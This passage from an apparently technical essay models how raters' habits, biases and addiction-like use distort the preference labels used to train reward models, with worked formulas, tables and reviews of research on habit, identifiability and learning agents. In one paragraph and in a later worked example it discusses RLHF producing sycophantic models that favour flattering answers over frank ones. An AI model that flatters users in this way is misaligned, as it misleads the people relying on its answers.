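A platform cannot tell the second version from the third by session length alone. If it made the second version slightly more compelling, raising p above about 0.91, the average net benefit would become negative. A user who foresaw this would stop visiting, even though sessions had been getting longer until then. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the people who publicly delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

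How a developer measures preference also matters. Redish describes experiments in which rats had to press a lever more and more times for each reward, and worked harder for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener. When the rats could choose between the two, most chose saccharin. Redish suggests that the two tests engaged different decision systems. Similarly, people might spend more time with one version of a chatbot but prefer another version's answers when comparing them directly.

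### Heavy use and addiction

Heavy use alone is weak evidence of addiction. A programmer may use a coding assistant all day because it is useful, and may keep using it after a price rise because their work depends on it. Redish notes that people would pay almost any price for oxygen, which nobody considers addictive. Better evidence would be that people use a product more than they want to, or keep using it despite harm they recognise.

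*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested for something closer to this, defining addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. The experiment took place in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults, according to a later policy brief by Allcott and colleagues. People who were temporarily paid to use social media less kept using it less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. When participants could limit their own future screen time, their use fell substantially, which suggests that many had been using their phones more than they wanted.

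From these results and an economic model of use, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This is a share of use, not the share of users who are addicted, and it depends on the model's assumptions. It also describes social media in 2020, and the share could be much lower for a chatbot that people open mainly for work. Still, if about a third of the visits in a training set came from self-control problems, a reward learned by treating every visit as a sign of value would be seriously distorted.

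The experiment does not show that Redish's mechanism was responsible. Repetition without values could also explain why the effects of the payments lasted, and a preference for immediate rewards could explain why people wanted limits. To fit a surge D, a developer would need to know which event causes it. The recent paper *Addiction spectrum disorder* notes that the reward is fairly clear in gambling but poorly defined for internet and smartphone use, and leaves open whether these are addictions. With a chatbot, the reward might be praise, relief from worry or an occasional brilliant answer.

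Comparing what people return to with what they say they enjoy may be more practical. *Solving the Global Opioid Crisis* describes a study of 749 people who were asked about four types of substance and ten behaviours, including gambling and gaming. Wanting was higher among people with more severe problems, while liking stayed fairly stable. A developer could look for a similar gap between users' return visits and their ratings of their conversations. But a widening gap would not prove addiction, because people also return more often to a tool they have learned to use well, without enjoying it more.

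## Writing a choice rule for a rater with habits

All three kinds of model can be added to the Boltzmann rule as an extra term alongside the difference in quality. These formulas adapt laboratory models to rating, which is a different kind of work, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

### Matching the laboratory to the labelling screen

In the laboratory, a habit connects a situation to a response, and in some models a reinforcer (something useful or pleasant that follows the response) strengthens the connection. Before writing a formula, a developer has to decide what counts as the situation, the response and the reinforcer for a rater.

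| | Laboratory task | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A picture, light or pair of spaceships that keeps coming back | The screen layout, the type of prompt, or the rater's last few responses |
| Response | Pressing a key or lever | Choosing a side of the screen, a label category, or a kind of answer, such as the longer one |
| Reinforcer | Food, points or money | Pay, a passed quality check, an earlier finish, or enjoyment of the text |

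The situation has to recur, and it could be the rater's own recent responses. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, asked 60 people to press keys as targets appeared on a screen, for 6,720 trials over two days. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence. The researchers measured habit by counting how often a person had pressed each key after the same two earlier presses. A similar count would help with a rater who habitually alternates between left and right. Counting what follows "left" would show a strong habit of choosing "right", which a tally of sides would miss because it would come out even.

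Some of the possible reinforcers favour a particular response. Quality checks can favour long answers, as in the earlier example, and a wish to finish early favours the first answer if the rater can choose it without reading the second. Equal pay for every click favours no response.

Enjoyment of the text is harder to classify. A paid annotator has usually read both answers before clicking, so the enjoyment doesn't depend on the click. In a chat product, the chosen answer may stay in the conversation, so choosing it can bring more of what the user likes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that raters may favour an answer that feels supportive even when they don't share the belief it supports. It also conjectures that labels produce more sycophantic models when people judge answers to their own prompts. But some of this enjoyment may belong in the reward r, since a warm tone can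 make an answer better. If a developer counts the same enjoyment both as quality and as a reinforcer, it will be hard to tell from the clicks how much each term contributes.

To use a model-free term, the modeler has to decide what counts as the reinforcer and have a record of when it arrived, while a repetition term requires only the rater's past responses.

### The basic rule

For a habit of choosing one side of the screen, the rule is

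P(left) = σ(βΔr + κH)

Here Δr is the reward of the left output minus that of the right, and κ is the weight of habit. H runs from −1, for a rater who has always chosen right, to 1, for one who has always chosen left. After each comparison it changes by

H ← H + α(s − H)

where s is 1 if the rater chose left and −1 if the rater chose right. This H is the difference between the two habit strengths in Miller and colleagues' model.

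Suppose β is 1 and the left answer is worse by 0.5. A rater with no habit picks it with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.38. Now suppose κ = 1.5 and the rater has been choosing left 80% of the time, so H = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Habit adds 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which raises the probability to σ(0.4) = 0.60, so the rater now picks the worse answer more often than the better one.

The same habit helps when the better answer is on the left. If the left answer is better by 0.5, the rater picks it with probability 0.80 instead of 0.62. When the answers are placed at random, the rater picks the better one about 60% of the time, compared with 62% without the habit, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would hardly notice the habit.

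This rater's habit would also fade. The rater now chooses left on about 70% of comparisons, which is too few to keep H at 0.6. With α = 0.01, H would take about 220 comparisons to fall to 0.3. Something else must have created the habit, such as a period when the stronger model's answers always appeared on the left. The self-sustaining habits described earlier require κ > 2.

Some raters favour one side from their first day. A constant, b, can represent this:

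P(left) = σ(b + βΔr + κH)

Without b, an analyst could mistake a fixed preference for a habit, because H is also high for someone who always favours the left. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk similarly distinguish annotators' relatively stable characteristics, which most research on annotator bias examines, from changes within one rater. In this rule, b is stable, while H changes as the rater works.

The rule extends to tasks with more than two labels, such as sorting tweets by sentiment. Each label k then has its own reward and habit strength, and the rater chooses it with probability proportional to exp(βr_k + κH_k).

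The closest published match is the simplest repetition model that Wagner and colleagues fitted to their participants' choices. On 15% of trials, two targets appeared and the participant could choose either. One paid a point 80% of the time and the other 20%. The probability of choosing the better target was

σ(θ_Q·ΔQ + θ_Rep·ΔR)

where ΔQ is the difference in learned value and ΔR is the difference in how often the person had made each response after the same two presses. Models in which habit grew with repetition explained the choices better than models with a constant habit strength.

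Participants also suppressed the habit when it conflicted with their goal and relied on it when the two agreed. This is a problem for a rule with a constant κ, because a rater might also resist a habit when one answer is obviously worse. The size of the habit effect in this experiment is a poor guide to κ for raters, because participants had only 600 milliseconds to respond.

### Habits of content, feedback and craving

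For a habit of choosing longer answers, H has to track length instead of position. Let H_long be 1 for a rater who has always chosen the longer answer and −1 for one who has always chosen the shorter. Let x be 1 if the longer answer is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Then

P(left) = σ(βΔr + κ·x·H_long)

With κ = 1.5 and H_long = 0.6, the rater picks the longer of two equally good answers 71% of the time, whichever side it is on, so randomizing the positions does not cancel the habit. A developer could also let x vary with the difference in length, so that two answers of nearly the same length hardly trigger the habit.

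A model-free term replaces the record of past choices with stored values:

P(left) = σ(βΔr + ω[Q(left) − Q(right)])

Here Q(left) is the stored value of the recurring response that a click on the left represents. If the longer answer is on the left, for example, Q(left) is the stored value of choosing the longer answer. The weight ω plays the same role as β(1 − w) in the hybrid model. Feedback u changes the stored value of the chosen response by η(u − Q), as in ordinary model-free learning.

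After a failed quality check, the value term for the chosen response falls while the habit term rises. Suppose a rater chooses the longer answer and fails the check, so that u = 0. With η = 0.1, a stored value of 0.8 falls to 0.72, while H_long rises from 0.600 to 0.604 because the rater has repeated the response. Checks whose results the rater sees are therefore especially useful for choosing between the two models.

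To model people using a product, a developer could make this term addiction-like by adding Redish's surge D to the prediction error. Suppose the stored value of choosing flattering answers reached 5.6 while that of frank answers stayed at 1, as with the drug and the meal after 100 uses. With ω = 0.5, that difference adds 2.3 to the log odds of choosing the flattering answer. Even if a frank answer were better by 1, the user would choose the flattering one with probability σ(2.3 − 1) = 0.79.

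Unlike the habit term, which can never exceed κ, this term keeps growing. After 1,000 choices it would be about 25, too large for any realistic difference in quality to matter. A developer who used it would probably need Redish's second version, in which the surge weakens with use.

### Why add habit to quality?

The sum inside the logistic function is convenient, and it also follows from a theory of why people have habits. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) propose that people balance reward against a penalty for departing from a default policy, a simpler set of tendencies that covers what they usually do.

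The researchers simulated this with two neural networks, one that chose the actions and another that learned a simplified default from the first. The simulated agent tended to repeat its past choices, much as rats do on the same task. The longer it had practised pressing a lever, the longer it took to stop once rewards no longer depended on pressing. The researchers checked whether the simulations reproduced general patterns of behaviour, but did not fit the model to individual people's choices.

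*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) uses the same kind of penalty and gives a formula for the best compromise. The person chooses each action with a probability proportional to its default probability times exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's value and λ is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1/λ, the second factor is exp(βQ).

For two outputs, the derivation is short. Let p be the probability that the rater chooses left and p₀ the default probability. The rater picks p to maximise

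p·Δr − λ·D(p, p₀)

where D(p, p₀) = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)]. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when p = p₀. At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference to the total, so the derivative is zero:

Δr − λ{ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]} = 0

Rearranging gives

ln[p/(1 − p)] = βΔr + ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

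The log odds of choosing left are therefore the sum of a quality term and a default term. If the default favors neither option, the default term is zero and the rule reduces to the Boltzmann rule.

In the worked example, the habit term of 0.9 corresponds to a default probability of 0.71. The next table shows what the rater would lose by choosing the left answer, which is the worse one, at different rates, with λ = 1.

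| Probability of choosing left | Expected loss of quality | Cost of departing from the default | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 0.71 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

The total is lowest at 0.60, which matches the choice rule. On this theory, the rater behaves sensibly given the effort of resisting the default. The developer still wants to recover Δr alone, because that effort doesn't affect which answer is better.

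The default can come from past choices. Piray and Daw trained a simulated agent 1,000 times to reach a goal in one of four rooms, and its default gradually shifted towards the route it took. The practised agent then did better than one with an even default when the goal moved within the same room, but worse when the goal moved to another room, because it kept entering the old one.

If a rater's default probability of choosing left were the recent share of left choices, (1 + H)/2, the exact habit term would be ln[(1 + H)/(1 − H)]. This is close to 2H when H is small, so a κ of 2 represents a default that fully copies past behaviour, and a smaller κ represents one closer to even. The exact term grows without limit as H approaches 1, so a rater who had only ever chosen left could never choose right. With the simpler term κH and κ = 1.5, that rater would still choose right 18% of the time when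 the answers were equally good. The simpler term is probably safer because real raters sometimes click at random.

*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, the journal version of the theory by Moskovitz and colleagues, points out another difference from Miller's rule. The theory's default learns from the probabilities behind a person's choices instead of from the choices themselves. If a rater has a 60% chance of choosing left, the default moves towards 60% whichever button the rater presses. In the update for H, this would mean replacing s with 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. A chance run of left clicks would then not strengthen the habit. But a developer sees only the clicks and would have to calculate the probabilities from the model.

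Other researchers have tested the additive form on behaviour. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* fitted it to the choices of mice that turned a wheel to report which side of a screen showed a pattern. The default was how often each mouse chose each side during the session. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* reports that people also lean towards a poor action if they often take it in other situations. This tendency was slightly weaker in people whose choices depended more on the situation (correlation −0.18).

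*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the penalty for departing from the default as a measure of reaction time. If this applies to labelling, raters should be slower when they choose against their habit, after adjusting for the length and difficulty of the text.

Incentives should reduce the influence of habit. Piray and Daw illustrate this with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the colour the word spells, even though reading the word is the default. If the default probability of naming the ink is 0.2 and a correct answer is worth 2, the formula gives a 65% chance of success. Doubling the reward raises it to 93%. Bonuses for accurate labels could work similarly, as long as the rater expects the checks to reward good judgement.

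### Adding habit or switching to it

A different possibility is that a rater judges some pairs carefully and labels others entirely out of habit. The rule is then a mixture:

P(left) = h·P(left by habit) + (1 − h)·σ(βΔr)

where h is the share of wholly habitual labels. Bernheim and Rangel's "hot" state and Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers both have this form.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* gives a good reason to take the mixture seriously. In its model, habits are fast and planning is slow, so planning is worthwhile only when the gain in accuracy justifies the time. Wagner and colleagues object that if people always calculate both a habitual and a considered response, it is hard to explain why habitual actions are faster.

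The additive rule and the mixture can make similar predictions when two answers are close in quality but very different ones when one answer is clearly better. Suppose a rater's habitual label is always "left". With h = 0.355, the mixture gives the same 60% as the additive rule in the worked example, but the two predictions diverge as the left answer gets worse.

| βΔr | Probability of left, adding | Probability of left, mixture |
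|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −2 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

Pairs with one terrible answer would therefore distinguish the rules well. Under the additive rule, every label contains some information about quality, but under the mixture, the wholly habitual labels contain none, so a developer who could identify them should discard them.

Zhang and colleagues model fast habits without a switch. In their model, a decision builds up over time, and habit gives the familiar option a head start. If the habit is strong, the decision can end before quality has had much influence. Wagner and colleagues modelled response times together with choices and found some support for this, as people's starting point shifted towards the habitual response when it agreed with their goal. Applying the model to raters would require separating the time they spend deciding from the time they spend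 reading, which may not be possible with ordinary labelling logs.

The additive rule is simpler to start with, because it needs only the order of the choices and keeps the logistic form that reward models already use. The mixture is better if habitual raters keep choosing obviously terrible answers.

### Earlier alternatives to the Boltzmann rater

Researchers have been changing the standard model of human choice for at least a decade, though mostly for reasons other than habit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) considers people with false beliefs or weak self-control, such as someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

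To represent temptation, they used hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 plus its delay. If delays are measured in days, $110 tomorrow counts as only $55, so $100 now is worth more. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44, slightly more than the $3.23 for $100 in 30 days. A person can therefore plan to wait for the $110 and then take the $100 when day 30 comes.

In one example from Evans and colleagues, someone chooses a doughnut shop on two outings and a vegetarian café on one. A model without temptation infers that the person prefers the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because the route can suggest that they set out for the café and gave in on the way. When 120 people judged similar routes, they also rated temptation, or an effort to avoid it, as the most plausible explanation.

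This model keeps the Boltzmann choice rule and changes the values that go into it. It could describe a user who picks a comforting answer now over advice that would help more later. But it doesn't include habit, so two earlier visits to the doughnut shop would not make a third more likely.

Knox and colleagues assume that a rater comparing two clips of a robot or game judges them by regret, which measures how much worse the actions were than the best available ones. The usual model instead compares the total reward within each clip. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both total −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second takes two steps and ends seven steps from the goal, so its regret is 2 + 7 − 5 = 4. The regret model therefore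 predicts that the rater will choose the first clip with probability σ(4) = 0.98.

Regret predicted real people's preferences better than the usual sum of rewards did in a simple driving-style grid task. There is also a proof that unlimited preferences generated by regret would identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, which the sum of rewards does not guarantee. However, the two models make the same predictions when both options start from the same place, run to the end and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them, so regret offers little help with ordinary comparisons of single answers. The regret model also leaves out the rater's earlier choices.

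A more recent approach keeps the usual rewards and adjusts β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, asked a language model to estimate the probability, D, that a cognitive bias had influenced each label. They then set

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, while one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05 and has little influence on the reward model. In their main tests, three-quarters of the training labels favoured the biased answer. The adjustment made the resulting models less likely to prefer biased answers, without harming their performance on unrelated tasks. These labels were simulations of bias, however, and did not come from habitual raters.

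This method would work poorly for habit. Lowering β can raise the probability of choosing the worse answer to 50%, but not to the 60% in the worked example. The language model is also given only one comparison at a time, so it might detect the gambler's fallacy in an answer, but it could not detect that a rater had pressed the left button 20 times in a row. Horter and colleagues cite earlier attempts to learn people's decision procedures directly, which often worked better when researchers built in known biases. That supports writing down a specific habit term instead of relying on a flexible model to learn one.

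Habit strength has already appeared in simulations of everyday behaviour. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built simulated people who act in a 3D environment. They collected 571 everyday habits from earlier research and used a language model to give each simulated person a selection, with a strength from 0 to 1 for each habit. The person then takes the action with the highest total of

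w·Q + (1 − w)·H

where Q is the action's value for the current goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight w falls with stress, mental depletion and cognitive load.

Suppose a useful action has Q = 0.8 and H = 0, while a habitual one has Q = 0.3 and H = 0.8. With w = 0.7, the useful action scores 0.56 and the habitual one 0.45. If strain halves w to 0.35, the habitual action scores higher, at 0.63 to 0.28. The simulated people seemed more human-like with habits than without them, but their habits do not grow with practice, and Bao and colleagues were not trying to infer what anyone values. A developer could borrow the idea by letting κ rise and β fall as a rater tires, but each change would add parameters to estimate from the same labels.

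## What the labels cannot settle without further assumptions

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value uniquely. Ordinary preference labels identify some parts of the habit model but not others. For example, a rater who keeps choosing answers with bulleted lists may like lists or may just be used to choosing them.

### The scale of reward

The labels determine only the product βΔr. If the product is 1, the reward gap Δr could be 1 with β = 1, or 4 with β = 0.25, so one cannot tell from the labels whether a rater is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

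The labels alone also don't settle what β means. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from behaviour. Both use the same formula, but economists derive it by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, partly for reasons an observer cannot see. On that reading, 1/β measures the size of those unseen reasons, and a rater who picks the apparently worse answer has made no mistake.

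Developers can set β to 1 and fit the rewards on that scale, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The scale matters when they add up rewards fitted separately to different raters, because more consistent raters then get more weight. It also matters when they balance reward against the penalty for moving the language model away from its starting point.

If β varies from label to label, the labels determine only the product of β and the gap in quality for each pair, so methods like Horter and colleagues' need an estimate of β from another source. Similarly, the size of the habit effect in units of reward, κH/β, depends on the choice of scale, but its size relative to a given gap in quality does not.

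### A habit for one side of the screen

The results below for side habits and content habits follow from the choice rule for habitual raters and do not come from a published study.

Suppose the developer places answers at random, and a rater's habit adds a constant k = κ|H| to the log odds of choosing one side. Let x stand for βΔr. The habit favours the better answer on half of the comparisons and the worse answer on the other half, so the rater picks the better answer with probability

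½[σ(x + k) + σ(x − k)]

If the dataset records which answer won but not where it stood, a developer who assumes the Boltzmann rule will convert this probability back into log odds. The result is

apparent x = x + ln[(eˣ + C)/(1 + C·eˣ)], where C = (eᵏ + e⁻ᵏ)/2

For k = 1.5, C is 2.35 and the formula gives the following values:

| True βΔr | Probability of picking the better answer | Apparent βΔr | Share of the true gap |
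|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.23 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 4.16 | 83% |

The habit preserves the order of the answers but shrinks the differences between them unevenly. Small gaps shrink by about 40%, while large gaps lose at most ln C, or 0.86. With β = 1, improving three answers by 1 each is worth as much as improving one answer by 3, but a developer who took the labels at face value would estimate the gains at 1.87 and 2.23, and so would undervalue small, widespread improvements. Combining raters who favour opposite sides does not help, because the shrinkage depends on the strength of the habit, not on its direction.

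Even without positions, unlimited labels would show that the Boltzmann rule does not fit. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, each apparent gap is 0.62, and the unrounded gaps add up to 1.25. The apparent gap between A and C is 1.36, so no set of rewards fits all three pairs. However, other departures from the Boltzmann rule can also cause such a mismatch.

Recording which side each answer appears on lets the developer separate a rater's preference for the better answer, k, from a lean to the left, x. The log odds of choosing the better answer are k + x when it is on the left and k − x when it is on the right. If these are 2.5 and 0.5, half their sum gives k = 1.5 and half their difference gives x = 1. The developer doesn't need to know why the rater leans left, since a fixed side bias cancels in the same way as a habit.

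### A habit for a kind of answer

Developers can move an answer to the other side of the screen, but they can't separate it from its own length or style. Let f be a number that describes each answer, such as its length in hundreds of words, or 1 if it contains a bulleted list and 0 if it doesn't. Let h be the strength of the rater's settled habit of choosing answers with a higher f. The choice rule is then

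P(A over B) = σ(β[r(A) − r(B)] + κh[f(A) − f(B)])

Moving the habit term inside the first bracket gives

P(A over B) = σ(β[r′(A) − r′(B)]), where r′ = r + (κh/β)·f

This is the Boltzmann rule for a rater who has no habit and whose reward is r′. The two raters would choose with the same probabilities on every pair, so no number of such labels, even on new prompts, would be enough to distinguish them.

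Suppose a rater compares answers that are equally good except that one has a list, and chooses the list 80% of the time. The log odds are 1.39, and h is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With β = 1, all of these explanations fit:

| Weight of habit (κ) | Habit term (κh) | Reward for a list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 2.31 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 1.68 | −0.29 |

With κ = 1.5, the rater likes lists, and habit has nearly tripled the effect of that liking. The liking led the rater to choose lists more often, which strengthened the habit. With κ = 2.8, the rater dislikes lists but chooses them out of habit. Something else must have started that habit, such as early guidelines that required lists, because without the habit the rater would choose lists only 43% of the time.

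The habit term is exactly equivalent to a reward only if it depends on the difference in f between the two answers. A rater might instead favour the longer answer by the same amount, however much longer it is. If this habit added 0.9 to the log odds for 200 words over 100, and for 300 over 200, it would also add 0.9 for 300 over 100. A reward for length that matched the first two pairs would have to add 1.8 for the third, so unlimited labels could rule out such a reward.

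A developer could separate habit from liking by tracking new raters from their first label. A new rater has made no earlier choices, so H = 0 and only the reward affects the first label. With κ = 1.5, the rater in the example would choose lists 62% of the time at first and 80% later, while a rater with no habit but a stronger liking for lists would start at 80%. Each rater gives only one first label, so this method needs many new raters, and some may bring habits from earlier jobs.

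Even an established habit fluctuates as the rater happens to choose more or fewer lists. With κ = 1.5 and α = 0.01, H would typically vary by about 0.08, which changes the probability of choosing a list by about two percentage points. Unlimited labels in their original order would reveal this dependence on recent choices, but a realistic number might not.

Both methods assume that the rater's taste doesn't change. Someone who came to like lists by reading many of them could show the same rise from 62% to 80%. An intervention, such as telling raters that lists no longer matter, could give better evidence because it changes the goal before the habit adjusts.

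*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for people who misperceive the outcomes of their choices. Suppose a user mistakes half of all failures for successes. Two options that succeed 60% and 40% of the time will then seem to succeed 80% and 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed 80% and 70% of the time will make the same choices with the same probabilities, if both users start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user is biased.

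Biechy and colleagues also show that an intervention can expose confirmation bias, in which people discount failures more heavily when they already believe in an option. After enough forced failures in a row, an unbiased user abandons the option, while a biased one is likely to keep choosing it. The test can fail when the misperception does not depend on the user's beliefs. No one has yet established whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias.

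### Many rewards fit any behaviour

The list example is a special case of a broader problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes the person's skills, biases and habits. The paper assumes an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would add nothing.

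The theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. For each reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. A rater who always chooses lists could therefore have any of these combinations, among many others:

- **A perfect planner:** The reward is 1 for whatever the rater does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the best action.
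- **A perfectly perverse planner:** The reward is −1 for whatever the rater does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the worst action.
- **No reward at all:** Every action is worth 0, and the planner chooses lists regardless.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. Any program that describes a compatible pair can also produce the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines can then build any of the three combinations above from that behaviour, so each combination is almost as simple as the simplest explanation.

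Favouring simpler programs also does not let us distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true planner and reward are more complicated than the three extreme combinations. A realistic planner has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, a preference for simplicity would favour wrong answers.

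These results hold only for programming languages that can express the basic steps briefly. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest, but they would need to know that explanation first. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

Observed behaviour cannot rule out that a rater wants nothing, or wants the opposite of everything they choose. No developer would seriously propose either, so the developer must be relying on something besides behaviour to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann call for explicit "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

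The Boltzmann rule is an assumption of this kind, because it treats every systematic tendency in a rater's choices as part of the reward. The habit model assumes that one such tendency belongs to the planner. Assumptions are still needed when the order of the labels is recorded, because the theorem also applies when each situation includes the rater's whole history. For example, a reward for lists that grows each time the rater chooses a list can produce the same choices as a growing habit.

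Knowing how someone reached a decision can help show what they wanted. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer who knew which information she had used could tell these motives apart, provided the observer understood what her thoughts referred to. Raters' explanations and response times might provide similar clues, but they also need interpreting.

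### Does a habit count as a preference?

A developer who fits the habit model and keeps only r is assuming that habits are not preferences. A more general rule would count part of the habit:

counted reward = r + λ(κh/β)·f

Here λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the habit adds nothing to the reward, and with λ = 1, the result is the reward that a Boltzmann model would infer. For the rater with κ = 1.5 in the list example, a list is worth 0.49 if λ = 0 and 1.39 if λ = 1. The labels are the same for every λ, so they cannot help the developer choose one. A developer who keeps the Boltzmann rule is still, in effect, choosing λ = 1.

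The best reason to exclude habits is that, by definition, they can persist when the person no longer wants the outcome. A rater who keeps following a guideline the company has withdrawn is not expressing a current preference. Nebe and colleagues' experiment also supports excluding habits, because people favoured shapes they had chosen often but did not report liking them more.

A habit may contain expertise. Suppose an experienced rater tends to choose medical answers that name a source, because those answers usually proved accurate when there was time to check. If the rater now has half a minute and can't verify either answer, removing the habit's effect from the labels would make the reward model worse at identifying accurate answers. Habits also form by repeating earlier choices, and in Collins's simulation this was enough for the habit process to favour the better option. A habit formed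 over many careful choices may reflect a rater's values better than one hurried judgement.

People also develop some habits on purpose. A rater might decide, after some thought, to favour answers that admit uncertainty, and practise this until it becomes automatic. The rater may then favour such answers even where the admission is useless, yet might still want to keep the rule, because judging each case separately would be slower and leave them more easily swayed by a confident tone.

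The assumption that habits are not preferences is therefore too broad. A better one is that a habit should not count if the rater would want to drop it, given time to think and the relevant facts. This would exclude the withdrawn guideline and include the deliberate rule, so λ would differ between habits. It best fits raters who report their own preferences. When raters judge on a company's behalf, in the role that Coyne describes, the company's current policy should decide which habits count.

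Asking raters which habits they endorse is still an imperfect test. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people report their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Experts may also reject a useful shortcut because they can't explain why it works. Checking answers for accuracy could help in the medical case, but no such check exists for a habit of preferring a warm tone.

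### People who are still learning what they like

In another line of research, people can be wrong about their own preferences for a while. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider an observer who sees someone's choices but not how rewarding each one was. Their example is a person who tries different kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers most. This setup describes a product's users better than paid raters, who do not receive the reward r.

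In one version, the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average loss compared with always choosing the best option approaches zero over time. An observer can learn which option is best by assuming it is the one the person chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses exceeds the person's by at most 1.

The observer generally cannot learn anything more about the person's preferences. Someone who always watches thrillers would be a no-regret learner whether they found comedies worthless or just as good, so no method can reliably recover the difference in reward between the two genres.

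The other version assumes a Boltzmann learner, who applies the Boltzmann rule to reward estimates that become accurate over time. The frequency of less rewarding choices now indicates how much worse the person finds them. If the person settles into choosing thrillers 80% of the time and comedies 20%, the estimated gap in reward is ln(0.8/0.2)/β, or 1.39/β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method's average error approaches zero as choices accumulate. But the observer has to know β and fix the overall level of the rewards by convention, and the guarantee is weak for options that the person rarely chooses.

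A rater with a lasting habit satisfies neither assumption. In the list example with κ = 2.8, the rater dislikes lists by 0.29 but chooses them 80% of the time. The average loss is almost a quarter of a point per comparison, and it does not shrink with experience. A Boltzmann rater with a fixed β also keeps making errors and so is not a no-regret learner, but its choices settle at the probabilities implied by the true reward. The habitual rater's choices settle at those implied by r′, so counting choices would give a reward of 1.39 for lists in every row of the table.

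A habit that fades would do less damage because it acts like a temporary error in the person's estimate of the reward. The guarantee for Boltzmann learners holds despite such errors if their total grows more slowly than the number of choices. A habit that decays to nothing can meet this condition, but one sustained by a real liking does not, because the error stays about the same size on every comparison.

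Confirmation bias can also prevent people from discovering which option is best. Biechy and colleagues prove that under some conditions, a learner with this bias has a positive probability of choosing an inferior option forever.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Some mistakes are easier to separate from preferences. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows that an observer can recover a person's goals even when that person has false beliefs about what will happen next. The person chooses between clips of behaviour, such as a robot moving across a grid to find treasure. They value each clip by adding the rewards within it to V, their own estimate of the reward still to come after the clip ends.

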